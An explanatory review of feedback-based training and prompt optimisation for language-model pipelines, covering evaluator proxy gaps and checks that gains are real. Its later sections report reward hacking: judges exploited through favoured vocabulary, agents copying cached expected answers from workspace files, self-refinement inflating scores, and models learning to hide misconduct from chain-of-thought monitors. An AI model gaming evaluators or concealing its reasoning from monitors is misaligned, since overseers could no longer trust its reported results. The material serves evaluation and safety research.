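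Critiques can have the opposite effect on doubt, encouraging a model to reconsider its mistakes. In Maniparambil and colleagues' logic puzzles, when the self-teacher had GPT-5.2's critique, its most likely next word was a self-correction, such as "Wait" or "But", at 23.9% of positions after an error and 7.7% after correct passages. When it had the solution instead, the figure was 4.9% in both places.

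### Better feedback for the self-teacher

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information helps if the student could work it out from what it will have when deployed. By this test, a final answer is a poor choice, while a hint, a plan or a critique of a specific error is better. They acknowledge that the literature only partly supports their ranking. They also list SDPO's 48.8% as evidence for program output, but they wrote before the replication.

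The rule is still useful for choosing what to include. On the Madeira question, the query writer could infer that it should search for the archipelago, because the question is about the island group and the summary mentions Madeira. It couldn't infer the population, so a self-teacher with the population in its prompt might teach the student to guess numbers.

The best evidence for error-specific critiques comes from two studies. Robert and Qader report that Kara and Ersoy had a critic copy the correct steps of the student's answer word for word and rewrite only the wrong ones. Training on these critiques scored 5.27 points higher than training on the standard solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. The critiques changed the self-teacher's predictions mainly at the student's mistakes, while the standard solution changed them throughout the answer, including where the student was right.

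Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles for 100 steps. Training with GRPO and distillation from critiques led to higher accuracy on puzzles unlike the training set than GRPO alone or distillation from solutions. Critiques written by the student model itself produced most of the gain that GPT-5.2's critiques did, and writing them added only 6% to the training time. The experiment is more relevant to new problems than SDPO's original test, but it was small. All the critics had the correct solution, so a developer without solutions may get worse critiques.

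Another approach is to remove the harmful part of the signal. Purified OPSD runs the model with the solution but without the question to find which predictions come from the solution alone, then discounts them. Qiu and Agarwal tested it on mathematics with thinking turned on for both the self-teacher and the student. After 100 training steps, it left three Qwen3 models 0.74 to 1.86 points above their starting accuracy, while standard OPSD left them 1.92 to 3.57 points below. The gain is modest, but it shows that a solution can teach the student something if training filters the signal.

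### Revisions, predicted critiques and lessons

A model can also use written feedback to write a better answer, instead of rereading the old one. Song and colleagues' method, RL from text feedback, does this in two ways. In the first, the model answers, receives a critique and revises its answer. It is then trained to produce the revised answer from the original question alone. For the Madeira question, the query writer would learn to write the corrected query without first receiving a critique of the old one.

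Unlike SDPO, training on revisions can teach a completely new approach, because the revision doesn't have to follow the original wording. The developer can also test the revision before training on it. But generating a second answer takes more compute. A revision can leak information too, for example by mentioning the critique.

Song and colleagues' second method trains the model to predict the critique of its answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. To predict that a critic will flag a repeated query, the model has to represent what is wrong with repeating it. This gives the model something to learn from even when every answer in a group fails. The critique has to be accurate, since the model would learn to predict a mistaken one just as readily. Both methods beat the paper's baselines on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

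SDPO relies on the model's existing ability to use feedback. Variational policy distillation instead alternates between training the self-teacher to turn feedback into successful answers and training the student to match the improved self-teacher. This could help a model that tends not to use its feedback, but a self-teacher that uses privileged information better may also leak more of it.

LANPO (Language-And-Numerical Policy Optimization) puts written feedback in the prompt instead of using it as a training target. It stores lessons from past attempts and adds relevant ones to the prompt when the model tries again. The numerical reward then drives the weight update. If a lesson such as "search for the wider region" turns one of eight failures into a success, GRPO's advantages are no longer zero.

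Lessons from the same problem can reveal its answer, and lessons from other problems can be irrelevant. LANPO therefore has the model reflect on an earlier attempt without telling it whether the attempt was right, and turns experience from other problems into general advice. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored higher on mathematics tests when trained with LANPO than with GRPO.

### Combining feedback with a reward

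The simplest combination is a weighted average of the two advantages. Hübotter and colleagues tried one with 90% of the weight on GRPO and 10% on SDPO. If every rollout fails, the "+" in the earlier example still gets an advantage of 0.1 × −1.39, or about −0.14, so the model can learn something.

The mixture clearly beat SDPO alone on the 0.6-billion-parameter model but did slightly worse on larger ones. Hübotter and colleagues concluded that the reward can hurt a strong model. The replication undermines this conclusion because the comparison used the training problems, where SDPO's tendency to memorise helps it.

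Adding a distillation loss to the reward can also make GRPO worse. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model that accepts images and tested it on five sets of visual reasoning problems. GRPO averaged 53.9%, OPSD 52.5% and a mixture of the two 52.9%. They attribute the mixture's result to the different scales of the reward and the distillation loss.

Their own method, RLSD, uses the reward to decide whether each token becomes more or less likely, and the self-teacher to decide by how much:

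token advantage = A × clip( (self-teacher's probability / student's probability)^sign(A), 0.8, 1.2 )

A is the usual GRPO advantage, and the clip keeps the multiplier between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the answer with the mistaken "+" is wrong and has a GRPO advantage of −0.58. The ratio for "+" is 0.25. Because A is negative, the formula inverts the ratio to 4 and then limits it to 1.2, so the token's advantage becomes −0.70. A token that the self-teacher favours can have its penalty reduced to −0.46 at most. The self-teacher can't turn a penalty into a reward, which limits the damage from a bad signal.

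RLSD averaged 56.2%, 2.3 points more than GRPO, using only the final answer as privileged information. Under the published settings, its adjustment to GRPO's advantages starts at half strength, changes an advantage by at most 10%, and fades to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, after which the method is the same as GRPO. The gain is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment and needs independent replication. Like GRPO, RLSD gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout fails.

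If a pipeline has a reliable automatic check and succeeds at least occasionally, the safest choice is to base updates on the reward and use written feedback to help assign credit or guide exploration. If almost every rollout fails, the reward provides too little signal to learn from, and critiques or revisions can help the model reach its first successes. The developer can then reduce the weight on written feedback as the success rate rises.

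Without a reliable check, written feedback may be the only signal, and the critic's accuracy matters more. In every case, the developer should include a run with the same self-teacher but no privileged information, and compare the results on new problems.

Memorisation isn't a concern when there is only one problem to solve. Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO to train on individual programming problems that the model almost never solved, updating the weights after each failed attempt. SDPO needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution. The method suits tasks such as optimising a single GPU kernel, where the developer needs one good program and can discard the trained weights afterwards.

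## When the system produces its own feedback

Language models wrote many of the critiques in the last two sections, and sometimes the model being trained critiqued itself. Such feedback is easy to produce, but it can repeat the mistakes it is supposed to catch. Its value depends on how much relevant information the evaluator has that the pipeline lacks.

### Four arrangements

The table uses the question-answering pipeline to separate four arrangements that are easy to confuse.

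| Arrangement | Example | Independent information that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A model criticises its own output | The query writer's model reviews the second query | Anything new in the second prompt, such as search results |
| A related model judges the output | A larger model from the same family grades the answer | Whatever the judge learned that the first model didn't |
| The system can read or alter the evaluation | An agent with file access finds the stored answers | None in the score, once the agent uses this access |
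| The evaluator changes alongside the system | A second optimiser rewrites the judge's prompt | The labels or tests that check each revision, if there are any |

If a model took the Madeira question to be about the parish, it will probably approve its own query about the parish. A list of missing articles would give it a reason to change the query. Checking its own output can help even without new information, because spotting a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding it. But small models are often poor at spotting their own mistakes, as Qwen3-1.7B was when it checked its own reasoning.

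A related judge model may catch more errors, but it will miss any that both models share, such as a false claim about Madeira that both learned in training.

The GPU kernels that read PyTorch's answer from memory are an example of the third arrangement. Their scores showed only that they had access to the answer. A developer has to remove that access and rerun the system to find out whether it can do the task.

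If the judge changes along with the pipeline, a rise in score from 0.6 to 0.8 could come from a better pipeline or from more lenient scoring. Rescoring the old output with the new judge separates these explanations, but determining which judge is more accurate requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

### Why selection finds the evaluator's errors

The score that an optimiser sees is a proxy, a stand-in for how well the pipeline does its task. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the gap between the two as:

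proxy gap = average score from the evaluator − average true quality

Both have to be on the same scale. True quality is an idealisation, which researchers estimate with independent tests or expert reviews.

A large gap between a judge's scores and the correct ones can be harmless. Suppose an optimiser is choosing among three prompts. One judge scores every prompt 0.2 too high, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Another is accurate except that it adds 0.3 for the phrase "based on the retrieved evidence", which appears only in prompt A's outputs, so it can rank A above a better prompt.

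| Prompt | True quality | Judge with a constant error | Judge that likes the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The first judge still picks C, the best prompt, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. The second judge picks A, the worst prompt, even though its average error is half the first judge's.

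An optimiser can exploit this without understanding the judge. Raising the true quality from 0.5 to 0.7 might take better queries and summaries, while adding a phrase that raises the score takes one line. If the optimiser keeps any change that raises the score, it will tend to find the phrase first.

The error can also be too rare to notice in a normal check of the judge. If one output in 100 contains the phrase, the judge's average error is only 0.003, and a random sample of 50 outputs has a 60% chance of not including the phrase at all. But a search through 300 outputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one that contains it, and the judge will favour that output.

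Wahi gives a numerical example of how the damage grows. A model can produce five answers, the best of which has a quality of 0.9 and appears 16% of the time. The evaluator is nearly right about the three most common answers but overrates two rare ones. It gives 0.92 to an answer worth 0.4, and a perfect score to an answer worth 0.1 that appears 0.5% of the time. The model writes several candidates, and the evaluator selects the one it scores highest. The averages below follow from Wahi's figures.

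| Candidates | Evaluator's score | True quality | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Selection helps at first because good answers are more common than overrated ones. With more than about eight candidates, selection starts to favor the overrated ones. The evaluator's score rises throughout, so it cannot be used to detect this change.

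Quality can also fall from the start. In a second version of the example, the evaluator overrates a worthless answer that makes up half of the model's output. Choosing between just two candidates then cuts the true quality from 0.31 to 0.18. Wahi also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who describe conditions under which quality improves steadily, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

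This problem differs from the lucky validation scores in Giummarra and colleagues' experiments. Luck doesn't carry over to new tasks, so a held-out set reveals it. New tasks can also show that an optimiser memorised the old ones. But a judge that gives higher scores to outputs containing a certain phrase will do so on the held-out set too, so finding its bias takes a different evaluator.

### Self-refinement experiments

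In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues tested what happens when a model writes and judges the same text. The result is an example of in-context reward hacking, in which a model exploits an evaluator through the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. Over five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, and another copy revised it. Human graders with a background in the humanities then scored the essays using the same rubric. Each essay had three graders, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay.

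The model's scores and the human scores started close together. Over the rounds, the model's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. On depth, detail and style, the human scores either levelled off after one revision or later declined.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without showing it the earlier drafts and comments. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on seeing that history and not just on using a model as a judge.

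Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same history, and it was wider when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw only one, the gap was not statistically significant. They suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

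A simple precaution is therefore to have the judge read each version without the history. The experiment doesn't show that this is enough, though, because the judge without the history never influenced the essays. An optimiser that revised the essays using that judge's feedback might have exploited its errors too. The researchers always used the same model for both roles, so their results also don't show how much it would help to use a different model as the judge.

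Pan and colleagues contrast their work with another 2024 experiment, by Alexander Pan and others, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging and also made them more toxic. Toxicity was a side effect that the objective didn't cover, whereas the essays got worse on the qualities the judge was supposed to measure.

GPT-4 also scored its own essays too highly, but the human scores rose towards the end, which suggested that better models might have less of a problem. More recent evidence on coding agents is less reassuring. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, in which agents repeatedly ran and revised code. The measured score improved without a gain on the real task in 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm design problems.

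These figures cover any improvement in the score that didn't carry over, so they may include ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate shortcuts. The feedback also came from running code, not from the agents' own opinions. But if agents often exploit a mechanical test, they will probably exploit a judge's weaknesses too. Zhao and colleagues also tried self-criticism as a defence. In this method, which they call retrospection, the agent reviews its work at random intervals or after a large jump in the score.

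Training weights on a model's judgements can produce similar failures, such as the padded mathematics solutions in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. But their best reward model, which was separate from the model being trained, still led to better results than rewarding correct answers.

### Four failures in practice

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports what went wrong over several months of running automatic prompt optimisers, mostly on contracts and compliance reviews. It is one author's account of ten private test suites with 9 to 100 cases each. The pass rates come from single runs with one family of models, and nobody else can reproduce them. The report is good evidence that these failures can happen, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

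**Copying the judge's vocabulary.** In one suite, an agent had to find faulty contract clauses and explain each one. A judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a paragraph full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not improve.

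These percentages probably come from few cases, since the suites that scored explanations this way had at most 19. With 19 or fewer, 23.1% has to be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% has to be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The two rates therefore come from different numbers of cases, and the improvement is at most nine extra passes. The unchanged precision still matters, because the explanations changed while the work they described did not improve.

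**Learning from a corrupted label.** Another program turned human reviewers' feedback into expected answers for the tests. It looked for a certain string in each record and labelled the clause as compliant if the string was missing. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, and the agent correctly reported this. But the program had wrongly labelled the case as compliant, so the judge counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to prevent similar reports.

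Neither the judge nor the optimiser malfunctioned. The bad label would have produced only one wrong score if it had been used once, but the optimiser used it as a target and removed correct instructions that the agent needed for other contracts.

**Promoting an empty rubric.** The optimiser was rewriting a judge's prompt to bring the judge's ratings of code closer to reference scores. One edit replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge returned loose prose. The program that read its output couldn't find any ratings, so it silently filled in 3 out of 5 for everything.

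The original judge was too generous and tended to give 4s and 5s. Suppose the reference scores for three programs are 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5. Its average error is 1.33. Giving all three a 3 would reduce the average error to 0.67, although it wouldn't distinguish better programs from worse ones. In Wahi's system, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser promoted the empty prompt.

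The evaluator was changing in this case, and the reference scores were the only independent information. The optimiser couldn't use them properly because the parser turned a complete failure into a plausible default rating. Returning an error or a missing value would have been safer. When describing the incident, Wahi credits only a human audit with finding the problem, but a later table lists it among the automatic rejections.

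In some early runs, agents could open files in a workspace that still held the results of previous evaluations, and they copied the expected answers from those files. One agent's log includes the sentence "We will output this exact string." The pass rate on a suite of 47 contract cases was 100%, and it fell to 68.1% after Wahi removed the file tools and the cached results.

The same happened on five other suites, where scores of 100% fell to between 35.3% and 88.9%. In one badly written case, the stored answer treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would conclude this, so the agents that matched the stored answer revealed that they had read the files.

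Some of the difference could come from losing the tools rather than from losing the answers. Without file access, one agent timed out on four cases until a revised prompt told it not to look for files. A cleaner comparison would leave the tools in place and delete only the cached results.

### Comparing weights, selection and prompts

Any kind of optimiser can exploit a judge that overrates long answers. Training can make a model wordier, selection can keep the longest candidate, and a prompt optimiser can add an instruction to elaborate. Wahi compares these three routes in a framework based on published results and small calculations, with no new experiments on language models.

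Selection can return only what the model already produces, so finding a rare exploit takes many candidates. Training can make a rare output common, but the change is hard to find by inspecting the weights. A prompt is easy to read and restore, but a single bad instruction in it affects every later output. A misleading explanation in one self-refinement exchange spoils only one answer.

It would be useful if a limit on how much the optimiser changes the pipeline also limited the damage. This works if the limit applies to behaviour. Trainers often measure the change in a model's output with the KL divergence from the original, the same measure that appears in SDPO's loss. If the evaluator's errors all lie within a range of width M, then:

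change in proxy gap ≤ M × √(KL / 2)

When the evaluator picks the best of n candidates, the KL divergence is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. In the five-answer example, the errors run from −0.1 to 0.9, so M is 1. With eight candidates, the KL divergence is at most 1.20, so the gap can grow by at most 0.78. It grew by 0.10, so the guarantee holds but is very loose.

Limiting the number of edits to a prompt does not guarantee this, because one line can change the model's behaviour more than a page of advice. Edit limits still make each change easier to review.

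A small change in behaviour isn't necessarily safer than a large one, because the risk depends on whether the change is towards the evaluator's errors. Wahi describes three worthless answers that are equally likely, one of which gets a perfect score from the evaluator, so the proxy gap is 0.33. A shift towards one of the other answers, with a KL divergence of 0.280, reduces the gap to 0.15. A shift towards the overrated answer, with a KL divergence about 20 times smaller, increases the gap to 0.40.

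The methods can also reinforce one another. Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of outputs, and a new prompt raises this to 20%. If the pipeline then writes ten candidates for each task, the chance that at least one contains the exploit rises from about 10% to 89%. Training on the winning candidates would then build the exploit into the weights. A developer who tested only the last stage might blame selection for a problem that began with the prompt.

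Evidence on which method is most vulnerable is limited. Wahi cites *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which found that reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that don't change the weights. A widely cited 25-fold difference comes from one example about social media engagement, and Wahi warns against treating it as a general ratio.

### Does richer feedback make exploitation easier?

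A judge's reasons can reveal to an optimiser which features the judge rewards. With scores alone, the optimiser has to find a favoured phrase by chance, which takes 100 attempts on average if one output in 100 contains it. If a critique mentions that the phrase is missing, the optimiser can find it after one attempt.

Wahi identifies this risk in a system designed to prevent the four failures. A reviewing model reads each proposed edit and explains any objections, and the optimiser can revise the edit up to three times. An edit that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better at satisfying that reviewer. Six edits lowered the pass rate after the reviewer had approved them, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. Comparing edits that passed immediately with those that passed after a retry would help show whether the objections caused harm.

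Reasons also make an evaluator's mistakes easier to see. In one of Wahi's code reviews, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to a program that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The score alone looks unremarkable, but the explanation praised the error handling as defensive, which shows where the judgment went wrong. Written comments also made the corrupted labels easier to catch, because some reviewers had described the violation in comments that contradicted the label.

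In Pan and colleagues' experiment, at least, exploitation depended more on whether the author and judge shared information than on how much they had. Giving both a longer shared history made exploitation worse, but giving only one of them a longer history made the gap smaller than when each saw a single round.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a judge's written reasons. In the essay experiment, the author always received both scores and comments. In the vocabulary case, Wahi says that nothing in the record of edits pointed to the judge's favourite terms, so the optimiser may have found them without written reasons. The score-only controls in earlier sections measured how much diagnostic feedback improved results, but didn't count exploits.

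A direct test would run the same optimiser against the same judge, with and without the judge's reasons, and use independent checks to count exploits. It would also have to measure how many exploits people catch, because the reasons could increase both numbers. For example, if the reasons raised the number of exploits from 10 to 20 per 100 runs, but people caught 80% of them instead of 30%, the number that went unnoticed would fall from seven to four.

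Until there are results like these, a developer can favour feedback that is hard to satisfy without doing the task. A list of missing articles reveals what the evaluator checks, but the easiest way for the query writer to shorten the list is to find the articles. A comment that an answer "doesn't sound well supported" is easier to satisfy without doing the task, by adding a phrase that makes the answer sound better supported.

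### Reading reasoning traces without rewarding them

Reasoning traces can reveal an exploit that the final output hides. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o look for reward hacking by a coding agent, then the company's most advanced model. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, than when it saw only actions and outputs. A weaker model could therefore help supervise a stronger one. The traces don't have to be complete or perfectly faithful, but they have to contain some sign of the problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a model that intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor if it writes down that intention.

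A developer or optimiser can use a trace to diagnose a failure, by reading why the query writer chose the parish and looking for a way to produce a better query. Making the trace's content part of the reward is different, because the score then depends on whether the reasoning looks acceptable to a grader. Penalising reasoning that reveals misconduct can train the system to leave the misconduct out of its traces but still engage in it.

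OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines also recommend live monitoring for misaligned actions, so the model's behavior would still be checked even with its reasoning hidden from the graders.

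This rule has been hard to follow. OpenAI found that it had accidentally shown graders reasoning traces while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. But it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and still expects monitorability to decline under enough training pressure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

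Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar errors at Anthropic. One error exposed about 8% of the reasoning traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These cases suggest that a written policy isn't enough. The training software should remove the trace before the output reaches the grader, and a test should confirm that it does.

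The rule conflicts with some of the training methods in earlier sections. Process reward models, for example, score written reasoning. For a mathematics problem, a developer can reduce the conflict by asking the model for a separate solution to show the user and scoring its steps instead of the private trace. SDPO has no grader that reads the trace, but it changes the probability of every word in the model's answer, including any reasoning written there. Keeping the trace out of the reward therefore doesn't protect it from this kind of training.

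Prompt optimisers such as GEPA can read traces without scoring them, because their feedback is separate from their scores. The developer should base the score on the answer and the agent's actions, and check that any LLM judge contributing to the score receives nothing else.

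## Checking that an improvement is real

Suppose a developer starts giving the question-answering pipeline's optimiser the list of missing articles, and accuracy rises from 60% to 68%. The list may have helped, but the optimiser may also have spent more money, copied training answers into a prompt, or exploited a weakness in the judge. The gain could also be due to chance if the test was small. Each of these explanations needs its own check.

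### Whether the feedback caused the gain

The first check is a score-only control, in which the optimiser gets only the overall score. If accuracy still reaches 68%, the list wasn't necessary. Side information improved results in the controls on optimize_anything, but it may not do so on a new task.

The next check is to shuffle the feedback, so that each rollout gets feedback on a different question. The Madeira failure, for example, might be paired with the articles missing from a question about a film. This detects gains that come from extra text or a familiar format instead of the feedback's content. Adhinarta and colleagues found such a case, where a solution to the wrong problem helped as much as the correct solution.

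Shuffled feedback can also make the optimiser worse, so the developer needs both controls. Suppose accuracy is 68% with real feedback, 64% with scores only and 59% with shuffled feedback. The real feedback added four points to what scores alone achieved. Comparing it only with shuffled feedback would overstate the gain as nine points, because the shuffled feedback lowered accuracy by five.

A version of this check that takes less compute looks only at a model's predictions. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a model people's written reasons for preferring one response to another. They measured how closely the criteria the model was likely to name matched those in the reason. At points where the reason made the model more certain, the similarity was 0.713 with the right reason and 0.647 with one from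 another example. The content of the reasons therefore affected the predictions, but only a training run with shuffled reasons could show that it made the trained model better.

The third check is to equalise the budgets. If a rollout and a critique each cost one cent, 1,000 rollouts cost $10 without critiques and $20 with them. The score-only control should then also get $20, enough for 2,000 rollouts. The budget should include calls to the model that reflects on failures and writes new prompts. In one of Wahi's runs these calls added little to the total, because diagnosing failures, then writing and reviewing an edit, took about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite took about 45 million. They matter more for an optimiser that reads dozens of files before every proposal.

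The developer should report how many evaluations a run actually used, as well as the limit. Giummarra and colleagues set GEPA a limit of 400 evaluations on MATH-500, but one run used 445 because GEPA finishes any validation it has started.

### Whether the gain carries over

The fourth check is to split the data by problem or topic, which the developer has to do before any optimisation begins. A random split of HotpotQA could put one question about the Madeira parish in the training set and another in the test set. A prompt with facts about Madeira would then look better than it is. In the SDPO replication, for example, there were large gains on the training problems and none on new ones.

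Public datasets can have the same fault. Hong and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection of human preferences between pairs of responses. After they removed ties and non-English examples, about 35% of the rows were exact duplicates. About 918 of the roughly 1,553 distinct validation rows also appeared in the training set, so they removed those too.

The fifth check is to repeat the whole optimisation with several seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Running the final prompt three times shows how much its score varies, but not whether another run of the optimiser would have found an equally good prompt.

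The last check is to score the pipeline with an evaluator the optimiser never saw, such as human graders, hidden tests, or a judge model from another company. This can reveal a bias in the original judge. It should come last because a developer who keeps revising the pipeline after seeing the new evaluator's scores is optimising against that evaluator too.

### How small test sets mislead

The optimiser could learn from 81 of the 100 contract cases in Wahi's largest suite. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on those cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence, and says this is the paper's only result that supports a claim about generalisation.

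The held-out gain of 11.1 points corresponds most closely to two extra passes, since each of the 19 cases is worth 5.3 points. If the new prompt were no better and exactly two results changed by chance, both would be improvements a quarter of the time. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case is worth 12 to 25 points.

A smaller gain on a larger test can be much stronger evidence. In Giummarra and colleagues' experiments, GEPA's prompt raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 7.6 points. Of the 250 problems, Qwen solved 22 that it had previously missed and missed three that it had previously solved. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 tests.

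Comparing both versions on the same tasks removes the noise caused by differences in task difficulty. Even so, if the two versions get different results on a fifth of the tasks, it takes about 80 tasks for a gain of 10 percentage points to be twice its standard error, and about 320 for a gain of 5.

### Winner's curse

The validation gains from luck that Giummarra and colleagues estimated are an example of the winner's curse, in which the best of many noisy candidates usually looks better than it is.

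Suppose 20 prompts would each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run. On 50 validation questions, the standard error of each score is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, or 6.9 points

The best of 20 independent scores is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 73% even though it is no better than the others. The table shows how this false gain depends on the number of prompts and questions.

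| Prompts tried | False gain with 50 questions | False gain with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 points | 4 points |
| 20 | 13 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 17 points | 9 points |

In practice the false gain is usually smaller, because an optimiser's prompts resemble one another and are tested on the same questions. The remedy is to choose the best-scoring prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

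The same problem can return when researchers compare several methods on the test set. Giummarra and colleagues made eight main comparisons. SkillOpt's 3.6-point gain with Qwen on MATH-500 had a p-value of 0.046, which many researchers would call significant. Correcting for the eight comparisons raised the p-value to 0.185.

### A deep-research agent on new topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these checks. The study used GEPA to rewrite two prompts in an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. One prompt was for the module that plans and writes the report, and the other was for the module that does the research.

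A report scores zero if its answer is wrong. Otherwise, its score from 0 to 1 depends on whether the cited pages exist, are relevant and support the claims, and whether the citations are numbered properly. GEPA also received the separate scores and the judges' reasons for marking down the weakest citations.

Lumer and colleagues used 24 questions for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing. They kept all questions about the same article in the same set, and no topic appeared in more than one set. They ran the optimisation three times.

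| Run | Validation gain | Gain on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

Every run produced a real improvement, but it was smaller than the gain in validation score. In the first run, the validation gain was 2.6 times the real gain.

Nearly half of the first run's winning text was a list of training questions with their answers and sources. Lumer and colleagues tested the original and optimised prompts on the 24 training questions to find out whether this list had raised the score. The gain was 0.090, close to the gain on new topics, and it was almost identical for questions from articles whose answers appeared in the prompt (0.089) and for the rest (0.090). They concluded that the copied answers had not raised the score, and that the inflated validation gain was mostly due to winner's curse.

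That test is weaker than it looks because it had only 24 questions. If scores varied as much as in the main test, the uncertainty is about 0.13 in either direction, so the true gain could be as large as 0.2. The agent also passed the correctness check on 92% of these questions with its original prompt, which left little room for copied answers to improve the results. The split between training and validation questions supports the same conclusion better. The two sets shared no topics, so copied training answers could hardly have raised the validation score.

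The study also includes a score-only control, with two runs for each version and 120 test questions. The average gain on new topics was 0.075 with separate scores and written feedback, and −0.021 with a single score. Lumer and colleagues call the detailed feedback "the causal ingredient". But one of the score-only runs accepted no changes, so the negative average seems to come from the other run, which lost about 0.04. The result favours detailed feedback, but it needs more runs. Scoring every report three times to reduce noise did not help, and the average gain was 0.059.

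The original judges, the agent and the model that rewrote the agent's prompts all came from OpenAI. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge on 12 of the test questions, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same questions. This suggests that the improvement wasn't specific to OpenAI's judges, although 12 questions are very few.

In the other check, Lumer and colleagues removed the copied answers from the optimised prompt and kept only its general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation. This version gained 0.047 on 100 new questions, while the full prompt gained 0.083. Neither the 0.047 gain nor the difference between the two prompts was statistically significant. The researchers describe the rules-only version as a hand-written baseline and say a developer could get most of the benefit by writing down the rules. But they took the rules from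 the optimiser's prompt, so the result doesn't show that a developer would have thought of them.

### A second round of optimisation

Developers often optimise a pipeline again when new kinds of failure appear. In July 2026, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested this repeated optimisation in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using 22 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They optimised an agent on 12 tasks, tested it on those and ten new ones, and then optimised it again on all 22. They used three optimisers, GEPA, Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL, each with 200 rollouts per round. All three researchers work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL.

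GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second. Much of the new text was lessons for particular tasks, including exact file paths and the output the tests expected. After the first round, GEPA's agent passed 54.5% of trials across all 22 tasks, compared with 56.8% for the original agent. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting.

Each task was run only twice, so the difference is one trial out of 44. The combined score also includes the 12 tasks that GEPA had already optimised for. The middle column below is the result of subtracting those trials, assuming their results carried over unchanged.

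| Agent | 12 original tasks, after round one | 10 new tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

On the new tasks alone, GEPA's agent looks worse than it does on the combined score, and Meta-Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL. But three trials out of 20 are too few to establish that GEPA's prompt did harm. The prompt itself is clearer evidence of overfitting, because it includes a lesson about configuring one web server, which is unlikely to help with other tasks.

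RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues credit this rule for its lead over GEPA, but GEPA could change only the prompt, while RELAI-VCL could also change tools and code. Some protection is still useful. In its second round, Meta-Harness produced only candidates that were worse than the existing agent, and its score fell by four trials. Keeping the existing agent unless a candidate beat it would have prevented the drop.

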